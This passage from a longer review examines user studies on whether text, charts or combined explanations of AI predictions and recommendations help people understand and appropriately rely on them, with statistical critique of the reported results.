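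The graphic version also differs in using colour to show which concept each keyphrase matches, which bold type can't do. But a text version could have used coloured words too. One of the two people who wanted a combination suggested this, having found the text version "too much text".

The experiment therefore compares a tested graphic design with a literal translation of it into text. Text written from scratch might have read, "This video mainly covers gradient descent (82% match) and touches on overfitting (41%)." This invented example needs no button and takes a few seconds to read. The text that worked better than diagrams in the 2019 music study was closer to this, with three short reasons for each artist. Graphics might still work better than such a sentence, but Ain and colleagues didn't test one.

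Thirty-six of the 54 participants found the detailed explanation, which had the longest lists, unnecessary, and several said they did not need it to decide whether to watch a video. But the researchers had asked them to explore the explanations, so the dense list may have lowered their opinion of text even though they would never have opened it at home.

Another experiment shows how much layout can affect whether people look at available information. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) gave 170 people hotel recommendations with guests' opinions as text, a table or a bar chart. Among the half who could click through to further detail, 56% of the table group and 50% of the chart group opened guests' comments on a particular feature, but only 4% of the text group did.

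Trust did not differ significantly between the three formats, averaging 3.91 for text, 3.99 for the table and 3.97 for the chart on a five-point scale. The extra clicking options raised trust from 3.86 to 4.05. Some CourseMapper participants described the graphics as the more interactive version, with bars that moved as they pointed at coloured words, so part of the graphics' advantage in trust there could come from that movement.

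### Whether personality changes the best format

Ain and colleagues tested whether each trait moderated the effect of format, meaning whether the gap between graphics and text grew or shrank with the trait. Three traits did so:

- Conscientiousness, or being organised and self-disciplined. Graphics raised trust and satisfaction among people with average or high scores, but not among those with low scores.
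- Agreeableness, or being cooperative and good-natured. Graphics raised perceived control only among highly agreeable people.
- Intuitive decision style, or deciding by hunches and first impressions. The advantage of graphics in trust was 0.42 points among the least intuitive people and 0.07 among the most intuitive.

None of the four ratings varied with need for cognition, familiarity with charts, technical expertise, a rational decision style or the other three personality traits (extraversion, openness and emotional stability).

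Testing ten traits against four ratings takes 40 tests. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about two of them would be significant by chance even if no trait mattered. Ain and colleagues found four significant results. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce four or more about 14% of the time. All four had p-values of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, just under the threshold. The researchers report that their findings survived a correction for multiple testing, but the correction can't have covered all 40 tests, because the standard method would then have required p-values of 0.005 or less for all four to pass.

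Size is a further problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the effect of graphics on intuitive people minus their effect on everyone else. Each of those effects rests on only half of the participants, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another adds to the uncertainty. Together these double the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. If the interaction is also half as large as the overall effect, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise, and the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many people. (The factor falls to 4 if the interaction is as large as the overall effect, and disappears if it is twice as large.)

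Ain and colleagues chose their sample size to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized overall effect of format. By Gelman's calculation, their chance of detecting an interaction half that size was only about 15%. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports a similarly low median chance of detecting a typical interaction, 18%, across 159 recent psychology studies. When the chance of detection is low, significant results also tend to overstate the effect, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. In Gelman's example, where the chance is 10%, those estimates are on average more than three times too high.

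So the four positive results and the 36 negative ones are all weak evidence. The result for intuitive people may also reflect a ceiling effect. They gave higher ratings on all four measures whatever the format, which left less room on the scale for graphics to improve on text.

Research on hotel recommendations gives little reason to expect the pattern for decision style to replicate. In the 170-person experiment, more intuitive people tended to be more satisfied with bar charts than with text. This is the opposite of the CourseMapper pattern, though it was also not significant after correction. In *Explaining Review-Based Recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2020) also showed 35 people screenshots of both tables and bar charts. The more rational people considered themselves, the higher they rated the tables and the lower they rated the charts. In the 150-person hotel experiment,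 rational people had leaned slightly towards charts.

In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers on explained recommendations and found similar contradictions. Results for familiarity with charts were mixed. Need for cognition had no effect in 15 of 17 results, but 12 of those 15 came from two papers. The surveyed papers all concern recommendations, so patients deciding how to manage chronic pain might respond differently.

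Ain and colleagues conclude that matching formats to personality may be unnecessary. Their tests are too weak to show that personality makes no difference. Designers can still accept the advice, because where traits did seem to matter, they changed how much graphics helped, and the researchers report no group for whom text did better. A personality questionnaire would therefore take up every learner's time without changing which version they received. Kouki and colleagues found only small effects of personality on which reasons persuaded music listeners.

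A larger experiment had similar results, though it did not compare formats. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI system that flagged abusive internet comments and explained its decisions with highlighted words and a bar chart. Age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted very little. Only age and openness were related to measured comprehension, and people ten years older scored, on average, about half a mark lower out of 15. Nimmo and colleagues suspect the openness result is a measurement error, because their ten-item personality questionnaire, which Ain and colleagues also used, measures that trait poorly.

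### Trust in a recommendation and the ability to reject it

Ain and colleagues conclude more broadly that simple, interactive graphics foster control, transparency, "appropriate trust" and satisfaction for most users. But the ratings show no significant advantage for graphics over text in control or transparency. No one used CourseMapper without explanations, so the experiment can't show that either format improved any of the four compared with no explanation.

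The claim about appropriate trust goes furthest beyond the data. Appropriate trust, like appropriate reliance, includes rejecting bad advice, but Ain and colleagues measured trust with eight questionnaire items and did not record whether participants turned down unsuitable videos. A score of 5.64 could come from people who judge the recommendations well or from people who accept all of them. Ain and colleagues also credit graphics with faster decisions, but they base this on participants' remarks rather than recorded times.

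Self-reports are a poor substitute for such a test. Nimmo and colleagues asked participants 12 questions about how the system worked, and their scores were almost unrelated to how well they thought they understood it (correlation 0.014) or how much they trusted it (0.029). Trust rose slightly with perceived understanding (0.204). When a CourseMapper user says that the graphics are clear and therefore trustworthy, this may reflect the same link between perceived understanding and trust.

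A direct test would mix some bad recommendations with good ones and count how many of the bad ones learners reject. For example, a statistics student who marks "regression" might receive a video about regression in psychotherapy, with a high similarity score because the words match. The colour band would make the wrong video look like an excellent choice. Keyphrases such as "childhood" and "therapy" would reveal the mistake in either version, but only to a student who looked beyond the score.

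## Charts of feature contributions read by lay users and specialists

Most CourseMapper users preferred graphics to text, but the researchers didn't check whether people read the graphics correctly. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) tested this in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, using explanations of a model's predictions of how long people would spend reading a news article. Lay users preferred the format they understood less well.

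### Adding text to a chart that lay users misread

In the first of two rounds, lay users and experts evaluated a graphic and a text explanation of the predicted reading times. The two groups differed strongly in how they coped with the formats. Lay users preferred the graphic but understood it significantly less well than the text.

For the second round, the researchers combined the graphic and the text into a hybrid explanation. Lay users understood the hybrid significantly better than the graphic alone and found it no harder to use.

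A designer whose users already like a chart therefore has a good reason to put text beside it. It is less clear that the chart adds anything to the text. Lay users had understood the text better than the chart in the first round, so in the second they may have answered from the text and ignored the chart. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert report that the hybrid improved comprehension compared with the chart alone, but the chart contributes to that improvement only if the hybrid also beats the text alone.

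*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a later paper by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, attributes people's preference for explanations they misread to cognitive biases. One candidate is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A detailed chart may give readers more chances to find a factor they expected to matter. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes the result as illusory satisfaction, meaning that novices were more likely than experts to be content with an explanation that had helped them less.

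### Books joined by lines

A second experiment also found that people preferred a graphic but understood text better, though its test of understanding was weaker. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) explained book recommendations with graphs in the mathematical sense (points joined by lines).

The researchers began by interviewing 12 people about a graph that linked readers to the books they had rated. The AI experts found it easy to interpret, and some saw no need to put it into words. Even so, they took a few seconds to work out which readers had similar tastes. The two people who knew least about AI tended to ignore the lines and look for authors or genres they recognised. Everyone wanted more information about the books, so the researchers redrew the graph with only books as its points. A line between two books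 meant that someone had read both, and colours showed similarities such as genre.

The researchers then showed 66 people three explanations of the same recommendation: the new graph, a SHAP chart and a sentence. One sentence said the system recommended *Howl's Moving Castle* because it was similar to three books in the person's reading history. The graph was the most popular, with 29 people ranking it first, and the SHAP chart was most often ranked last. But the sentence scored significantly higher than the graph on what the researchers call objective understanding (p = 0.046). The SHAP chart's score did not differ significantly from either of the others.

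That score comes from participants' ratings of how much they agreed with three statements about why the system had chosen the book, not from a quiz with right and wrong answers. One statement was that the book resembled others they had picked earlier. The sentence gave this same reason, so people who had just read it would tend to agree. The lines in the graph stood for shared readers, so someone who read them carefully might have agreed less. The result may therefore reflect the difference in content more than how well people understood each format.

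Delarue and colleagues also found that the advantage of text over the graph was significant among the 23 self-described AI experts but not among the 11 non-experts. They contrast this with the news experiment, where lay users did better with text. But with so few non-experts, they could easily have missed a real difference. Preferences did not vary detectably with expertise.

### Three ways to draw the same SHAP values

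The same feature contributions can be drawn as quite different charts. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three common ones, the bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot.

The loan applicant from the invented example has an estimated default risk of 48%, against an average of 20%. Each plot would place the three contributions at different points on a horizontal axis:

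| Plot | Missed payments (+25) | Short employment (+10) | Savings (−7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 0 to +25 | 0 to +10 | 0 to −7 |
| Waterfall plot | 20 to 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 to 48 |
| Force plot | 23 to 48 | 13 to 23 | 48 to 55 |

In the bar chart, every bar starts at zero. Readers can easily rank the features by bar length and see which ones raised the estimate, but the bars don't show the average or the final prediction.

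A waterfall plot, such as the loan chart described earlier, starts at the average, and each bar begins where the previous one ended. This layout shows that SHAP contributions add up (additivity), but readers have to compare bars that start in different places.

The force plot shows all the contributions in one strip. Segments that raise the estimate sit on the left and segments that lower it sit on the right, and they meet at the prediction as if pushing against each other. A reader can compare the total increase with the total decrease, here 35 points against 7. But the 20% average is hard to interpret because its mark falls partway along the segment for short employment.

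### A quiz on house prices

Collaris and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. They recruited 267 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three plots (bar, waterfall and force), each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each plot. Two questions were about importance (which features mattered most), four were about direction (which features raised or lowered the price), and three were about additivity (such as how much two features together changed the price). The researchers expected the waterfall and force plots to work better than plain bars, especially for people with more relevant skills.

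Participants did no better overall with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, and they did worse with the force plot. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had a roughly 87% chance of answering a question about importance correctly with the bar chart and a 77% chance with the force plot. Questions about direction and additivity were much harder, and a typical participant got slightly under half of them right even with the bar chart.

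Surprisingly, the waterfall plot didn't help more with additivity, even though its layout shows how the contributions add up. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading a more complicated chart cancelled out the benefit. People who saw the waterfall plot second, after practising on another chart, did slightly better on direction and additivity than those who saw the bar chart second, which suggests some learning. People who read such charts regularly might therefore get more out of a waterfall plot than these newcomers did.

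The researchers also tested whether unusual design choices were to blame. The standard waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, and the force plot puts the features that raise the price on the left, where many people would expect those that lower it. Reversing both choices produced no significant improvement in a second experiment with 279 more people. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller in this experiment, but the evidence for that is weak. Its layout could also explain part of the disadvantage, since it runs along a single horizontal strip while the other two plots stack their bars vertically.

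People's opinions matched their performance better here than in the news experiment. They rated the force plot as less informative, and those who found a plot more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. Participants gave these ratings right after answering nine questions on the plot, so they knew from experience how hard it was to use, unlike people who rate a chart after only looking at it.

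Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts for everyone, whatever their skill with charts or experience with AI. This is reasonable advice for choosing among the three plots. But the experiment had no text version, so it doesn't show that a bar chart works better than a short written explanation. It also didn't include people without a degree, who might find all three plots harder to read.

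### Reading more into a chart than it contains

The researchers also asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall.

Suppose a house has seven rooms, and the number of rooms adds $40,000 to its predicted price. This contribution doesn't show how the prediction would change if the house had more or fewer rooms. If the model treats all room counts above six alike, an eighth room wouldn't change the predicted price.

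The same inference would be more or less sound with LIME, another popular method. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for cases similar to the one being explained, so its numbers approximate how far the prediction would move if a feature changed slightly. Both methods can produce the same kind of bar chart, and readers can't tell from the bars alone which conclusions are safe.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the question about the model using common sense about real houses, for example that more crime makes them cheaper. Someone who does this will not notice when a model has learned something strange.

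Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of mistake directly. They gave 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement, such as blood glucose, was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changed as two measurements varied
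- a counterfactual, in words
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart of importance, for instance, showed whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk, because the length of a bar shows only how much a measurement matters.

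People judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what they could not infer. They did best with the counterfactual, at 39%, while the researchers' figures imply only about 20% for the bar chart. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%.

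Part of this may come from the quiz, because people expect test questions to have answers and so may hesitate to choose "cannot infer" or, in the house-price experiment, "You cannot tell". But that reluctance should affect all four explanations about equally, so it doesn't explain why the bar chart did worse than the counterfactual.

With the bar chart, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. People who scored higher on the statements that could be settled were not significantly better at spotting those that couldn't.

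Xuan and colleagues put a short description next to each explanation, and the one beside the bar chart stated that higher values meant more important factors. Many people still drew conclusions that the chart didn't support, which suggests that a caption should also rule out the most tempting mistake. For the house-price chart, it might add, "These bars do not show how the price would change if the house were different." The experiment didn't test such a caption.

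### Varying the technique and the display separately

Xuan and colleagues showed each type of explanation in its most common form, so the format changed along with the content. They say explicitly that they were not trying to find the best format. Although the counterfactual was in words, we can't conclude from their study that words are safer than charts.

In his doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) separated the effects of explanation technique and display. His experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 2025, presented feature contributions, rules and counterfactuals, each as either graphics or text. The technique mainly affected how well participants understood the explanation, while the display mainly affected how confident they felt.

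If this holds generally, a bank's choice between feature contributions and a counterfactual determines what applicants will understand, while its choice between a chart and a paragraph mostly changes how confident they feel. The format still matters, because confidence helps only when people have understood correctly.

The news experiment was an exception, as lay users' understanding differed significantly between the graphic and the text. The choice of graphic may be one reason. In the house-price quiz, people read a force plot less accurately than a bar chart of the same numbers, so the effect of "graphics" in any experiment depends partly on which graphic the researchers drew.

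### Explanations that people barely look at

Quizzes make people study an explanation. The house-price experiment took participants about 25 minutes, and they needed the plots to answer the questions. Someone who only has a decision to make may look at the plots much less closely.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare how different explanation formats affect trust. Participants used a table of grades, finances and family background to judge whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, red and green highlights in the table, a bar chart, or a longer text. All three explanations showed feature contributions.

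In the bar chart and text groups, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation. It told participants to pick the wrong answer to prove they were reading. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

The researchers first suspected that these people weren't taking the task seriously, but their answers were as good as those from an earlier laboratory study. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so people had little reason to read the explanation. Across the experiment, they spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds.

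Format also affected how long people took to make their final choice. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4.0 times with the text. Much of the extra time with the text was probably spent reading it.

In the data for the 283 participants in the analysis, people also changed their minds more often with the slower formats. Among those with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer after a disagreement were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the range for text runs from about 2 to 22. The comparison with no explanation is also flawed because the researchers ran the bar chart and text groups later, with a real model, whereas the earlier groups received suggestions that the researchers had chosen by hand.

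Switching is useful only if people do it when the AI is right. Spillner and colleagues give these rates for cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice:

| Participants and format | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

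People with no AI experience followed the text almost as often when it defended a wrong answer as when it defended a right one, so it persuaded them but hardly helped them spot errors. People with AI experience were somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones with text, but with the bar chart they switched answers slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The exact figures may be unreliable because some of these groups are small and the researchers did not test the differences between formats.

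Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so participants would have done just as well by accepting every suggestion without reading any explanation.

*When recommendations are explainable*, an eye-tracking study of 277 people, found that explanations improved people's understanding of a recommender system. Statistical modelling linked this improvement to how much people looked at the explanations. Adding illustrations did not reliably help and could make people judge the system less favourably. Pictures may draw attention without directing it to the relevant information.

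### AI training and faith in numbers

Knowing more about AI did not help people read SHAP plots in the house-price quiz, although the survey that described novices' illusory satisfaction concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations. When Collaris and colleagues combined their two samples, those who knew more about AI rated the plots as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The combined sample of 546 people was far larger than in most such experiments, but the effect was small, and participants had rated their own knowledge, so some may have overestimated it.

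People with AI training may trust numbers for what they represent and check less carefully what they mean. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two groups, one with a background in AI and one without. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain language, another described its actions in plain language without reasons, and the third displayed numbers.

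The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how useful each action is likely to be in each situation. The robot learns these estimates by trial and error and takes the action with the highest value. If "left" has a value of 0.8 and "right" has 0.3, an observer can tell that the robot will go left, but not whether it is avoiding a boulder or heading for a bridge.

Participants rated each robot on measures such as how intelligent and understandable it was and how much confidence they had in it. They also ranked the robots and gave their reasons. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and that the group with an AI background was more prone to it.

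*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier discussion of the experiment, reports that the groups had different reasons. People with AI training associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without AI training assumed the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show that either group would have made worse decisions. The sentences with reasons also included information that the Q-values lacked, so the formats differed in more than presentation. But all three robots behaved identically, so the numbers were no reason to think that one was cleverer than the others.

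This finding complicates the result of the student experiment, where people with AI experience were harder to persuade with text. They may be more sceptical of fluent sentences than of figures, which would fit their higher rate of over-reliance with the bar chart. No experiment has tested this directly, and the two studies defined "AI experience" differently.

*Explainability Pitfalls* also warns that a company could deliberately exploit this faith by adding manipulated figures to win trust. The figures wouldn't need to be very sophisticated, since lay users may be impressed by numbers they can't follow, and specialists may not check them because they assume they could follow them if they tried.

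## A probability network explained in words, in colour and in both

The news-article experiment showed that text helps lay users who have a chart, but not whether the chart adds anything to the text. Testing that requires one group with words, one with graphics and one with both, and questions that have right answers. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, with a fourth group that saw no explanation.

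### A network for an invented skin condition

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities behind each fact. One of the two networks in the experiment concerns Dermascare, a made-up skin condition among the residents of Podunk. It has these arrows:

- from visiting Podunk Beach to using Dunkalot Sunscreen, eating Jumbo's Ice Cream and having Dermascare
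- from using the sunscreen to having Dermascare
- from Dermascare to two possible symptoms, bruising and peeling
- from a genetic mutation to peeling, which it can also cause

The table behind Dermascare gives its probability for each combination of beach visit and sunscreen use. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, show such a table for lung cancer. In their example, a smoker exposed to high pollution has a 5% chance of cancer, and a non-smoker exposed to low pollution has a 0.1% chance. To get the probability of any complete set of facts, software multiplies one entry from each table:

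P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each X is a fact, its parents are the facts whose arrows point to it, and the vertical bar means "given". The software can use these products to calculate how one observation, which Nyberg and colleagues call a finding, changes the probabilities of the other facts.

A finding can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows. For example, learning that someone used sunscreen raises the probability that they went to the beach, even though using sunscreen doesn't cause beach visits.

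Findings also interact, often in ways people find hard to follow. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 residents have Dermascare, 100 have the mutation and 10 have both, and that everyone with either one, and no one else, has peeling skin. Then 190 people are peeling, and 100 of them have Dermascare, so peeling raises the probability of Dermascare from 10% to 53%. But of the 100 people with the mutation, all of whom are peeling, only 10 have Dermascare. Once we learn that a peeling resident has the mutation, the probability falls back to 10%. This pattern is called explaining away, and Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024) give it as a reason Bayesian networks can seem counterintuitive.

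### From 28 points to sentences and colours

Nyberg and colleagues define a finding's contribution as the difference it makes to the target probability when all the other findings are already known. SHAP instead averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. Under Nyberg and colleagues' definition, the contributions need not add up to the findings' combined effect. In the invented loan example, missed payments would get 29 points and short employment 14, a total of 43, although together they raise the estimate by only 35.

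The researchers also measure how much of a contribution comes through each path, by comparing the network with and without certain arrows. In one version of the Podunk network, learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 points. The path through the beach adds 32 points, because people who used the sunscreen are more likely to have visited the beach, which raises the risk. The direct path subtracts 4 points, because the sunscreen itself lowers the risk slightly.

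A template turns these values into text. Its fixed wording lists the paths from strongest to weakest and ends with the overall effect, and its slots take a verb that depends on the size and direction of each number:

| Step in the explanation | Value | Words in the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen's effect on the probability of a beach visit | +51 points | "increases" |
| Effect on Dermascare through the beach | +32 points | "greatly increases" |
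| Direct effect on Dermascare | −4 points | "slightly reduces" |
| Overall effect on Dermascare | +28 points | "moderately increases" |

The words are easier to read than the numbers but less exact. Only four points separate "greatly" from "moderately" here, and a reader can't check that a great increase and a slight reduction combine to make a moderate increase.

The graphic version has almost the same content. Each size and direction of change has its own colour, with dark green for a great increase. On the sunscreen page, the arrows along the beach path are dark green, and the parts of the network that make little difference, such as bruising and peeling, fade into the background. Animations then light up the arrows one by one, first along the stronger path and then along the weaker one, while the probabilities of the facts along the path change. The animation for peeling first shows its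 contribution without the mutation, then adds the mutation and shows how much of that contribution is left.

The hybrid puts the text box beside the coloured network, and each animation follows the same steps as a description in the text.

### Forty questions and four groups

The participants were English speakers in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first worked through a tutorial on a network about a car battery, and 55 people dropped out, ran out of time or got fewer than half of its questions right. The remaining 124 were randomly assigned to four groups of 30 to 32 and practised with any explanations their group would have. The group with no explanation saw the plain network and the scale of colours and verbs.

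Each person then answered 40 multiple-choice questions about the Podunk network and another involving laboratory rats:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4 | Where is Jumbo's Ice Cream mainly on sale? |
| Inference from the story | 9 | Before we have any findings, how would an absence of bruising change the probability of peeling? |
| Single finding | 11 | Which further finding would most increase the probability of Dermascare? |
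| Interacting findings | 7 | If we didn't know about the mutation, how much would peeling increase the probability? |
| Path | 6 | How much does the sunscreen finding increase the probability by way of the beach? |
| Path with further inference | 3 | If we also learned that the person ate the ice cream, how would the probability change? |

Participants earned a fixed £6 plus 25 pence for each correct answer. To stop them from relying on common sense, the researchers made two versions of each network with different correct answers. In one version of Podunk, the path through the beach matters more, and in the other the direct path does.

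### What the explanations improved

All three kinds of explanation helped with questions about single findings, interacting findings and paths. The table compares each with no explanation, using odds ratios:

| Type of question | Words and graphics | Words | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single finding | 13.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Interacting findings | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Path | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For someone with a 40% chance of answering correctly without an explanation, an odds ratio of 13.5 would mean a 90% chance with one, and an odds ratio of 2.7 would mean a 64% chance. All nine improvements were statistically significant and large for this field, ranging from 0.21 to 0.51 of a mark per question.

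The explanations made no detectable difference on the first two types of question, which people could answer from the story and the plain network. This result, which the researchers had predicted, makes it less likely that the groups with explanations did better just because they were more able or tried harder.

No format helped with the questions that required further inference about a path. To answer the ice cream question, for example, people had to notice that eating ice cream suggests a beach visit and then apply what they had read or seen about the beach. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this result to the short training. The experiment had only three such questions, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. In this experiment, the explanations helped people find out what the network had calculated, but there is no sign that they taught people to reason with it.

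### When two formats beat one

Comparing the formats with one another gives smaller and less certain differences. The p-values here come from the researchers' appendix, and odds ratios above 1 favour the first format named:

| Type of question | Both vs words | Both vs graphics | Words vs graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single finding | 1.34 (p = 0.875) | 2.40 (p = 0.007) | 1.79 (p = 0.165) |
| Interacting findings | 1.34 (p = 0.909) | 1.95 (p = 0.128) | 1.45 (p = 0.736) |
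| Path | 2.19 (p = 0.075) | 1.96 (p = 0.168) | 0.90 (p = 0.999) |

The hybrid clearly outperformed graphics on single findings. Nyberg and colleagues also report that it significantly outperformed words on path questions (p < 0.05), but the appendix gives p = 0.075 for that comparison.

The discrepancy probably comes from the choice of test. The published odds ratio and standard error imply p = 0.013 in a two-sided test, or 0.075 after correcting for the six possible comparisons among four groups. But the researchers had predicted that the hybrid would do better, which could justify a one-sided test that counts only differences in that direction. With the same correction, a one-sided test gives about 0.04, and the other hybrid comparisons stay on the same side of 0.05 as reported. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers don't say which test they used. The choice of test doesn't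 change the estimated odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval, before any correction, runs from about 1.2 to 4.1, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

This is moderate evidence that adding graphics to words can help when people have to follow paths. There is no such evidence for questions about single findings, so a designer who expects only those questions could reasonably leave out the graphics.

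The hybrid had the highest estimate for all three types, but it did not significantly beat both single formats on any of them. All its results came from the same 30 people, so a slightly stronger group could have raised every estimate. Nine of the 30 had no experience with Bayesian networks, compared with 17 of the 31 people in each single-format group. The hybrid group had also done better in the car battery tutorial than the group with no explanation. The researchers adjusted for tutorial scores, which should remove part of this advantage.

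The results showed no sign of the redundancy effect. The hybrid group did at least as well as the others, even though its words and graphics repeated each other almost completely.

Interviews about a similar task suggest why two formats might help most with paths. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, let 24 people move freely between a causal diagram, a plain description and a story while they worked out the effects of changes. Everyone used the diagram or its numbers to see what was connected, and 20 turned to the plain description to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. When some paths pushed a result up and others pushed it down, the diagram often did not show which would outweigh the other. Fourteen people checked one source against another or against what they knew.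 The sunscreen finding also involves competing paths, but its coloured arrows already show whether each effect is positive or negative, so people would have needed the words less than Deng and colleagues' participants did.

Including words may matter more than the style they are written in. In a separate experiment, 240 people saw the diagrams, half with plain descriptions and half with stories containing the same facts. The story group answered 91.5% of questions correctly and the description group 87.9%, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis.

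### Advantages for words, and limits of a small network

The researchers asked all the questions in words, and many of the possible answers were phrases such as "greatly increases". Someone with the text could look for the matching phrase, while someone with the graphics had to find dark green on the scale and translate it into words. This may explain some of the advantage of words over graphics on single findings. Graphics did about as well as words on paths despite the extra step, which makes the path results more interesting.

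The graphics group was also weaker at spatial reasoning. In a test that asks people to picture where the holes will be when a folded, punched sheet of paper is opened, it averaged 43%, compared with 54% for the words group, 60% for the hybrid group and 62% for the group with no explanation. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this lowered the graphics group's scores on the networks. The effect was probably small, because folding scores were only weakly related to network scores, and adjusting for folding scores changed none of the conclusions.

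A more serious limitation is that both networks were small. Every fact had only two possible states, and the researchers wrote the text and drew the graphics by hand according to their rules. In a larger network, describing every arrow on every path quickly becomes impractical. A chain of ten stages with two alternative routes at each would contain 1,024 paths, and a program would have to choose a few to explain, whether in text or animation.

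The participants were also unusually well prepared. At least 109 of the 124 had a degree, all had passed a tutorial, and those with animations had to play them before continuing. In the student drop-out experiment, by contrast, most people missed an instruction hidden inside an explanation. Nyberg and colleagues therefore show how the formats can help attentive people. The formats may help a busy clinician or a patient at home much less.

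### Colour, motion or both?

The graphics combined colour with animation, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Animation can show two paths that share an arrow one at a time, whereas in a still picture they overlap.

In education, where researchers have studied animation most, its average benefit is small. Berney and Betrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, combined 61 studies with 7,036 learners and found that those who saw animations scored 0.226 standard deviations higher than those who saw still graphics. The advantage was 0.883 in lessons without accompanying text. Words may therefore provide some of the same benefit as motion, so the animations may have added less to the hybrid version than to the graphics-only one. But other differences between lessons with and without text could also explain the larger advantage.

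The benefit also depends on what people have to learn. In *When learning from animations is more successful than learning from static pictures*, Ploetzner, Berney and Bétrancourt (2021) showed 88 students a gear mechanism as one picture, four pictures or an animation. Students who saw the animation were best at recognising how the parts moved, whereas those who saw pictures were best at recognising how the parts fitted together. A Bayesian network doesn't move, and learning its layout of arrows is more like learning how the parts fit together. But its updates happen in steps, which an animation can show in order.

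Animating a graphic can make it less effective when the still version is already clear. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 American adults to choose between two equally effective treatments, which caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and 14% of patients. The basic display was a still grid of 100 squares for each treatment, with the squares for affected patients coloured in and grouped together. None of the eight animated versions significantly improved choices, knowledge or ratings, and most made at least some results worse. Several scattered and shuffled the coloured squares to show that side effects occur at random, which made the totals harder to judge. An animation that filled in the grouped squares one by one did as well as the still grid.

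A fifth group in the Bayesian network experiment, with a coloured network that stayed still, would have shown whether the animations were worth building.

### Ratings that hide differences in understanding

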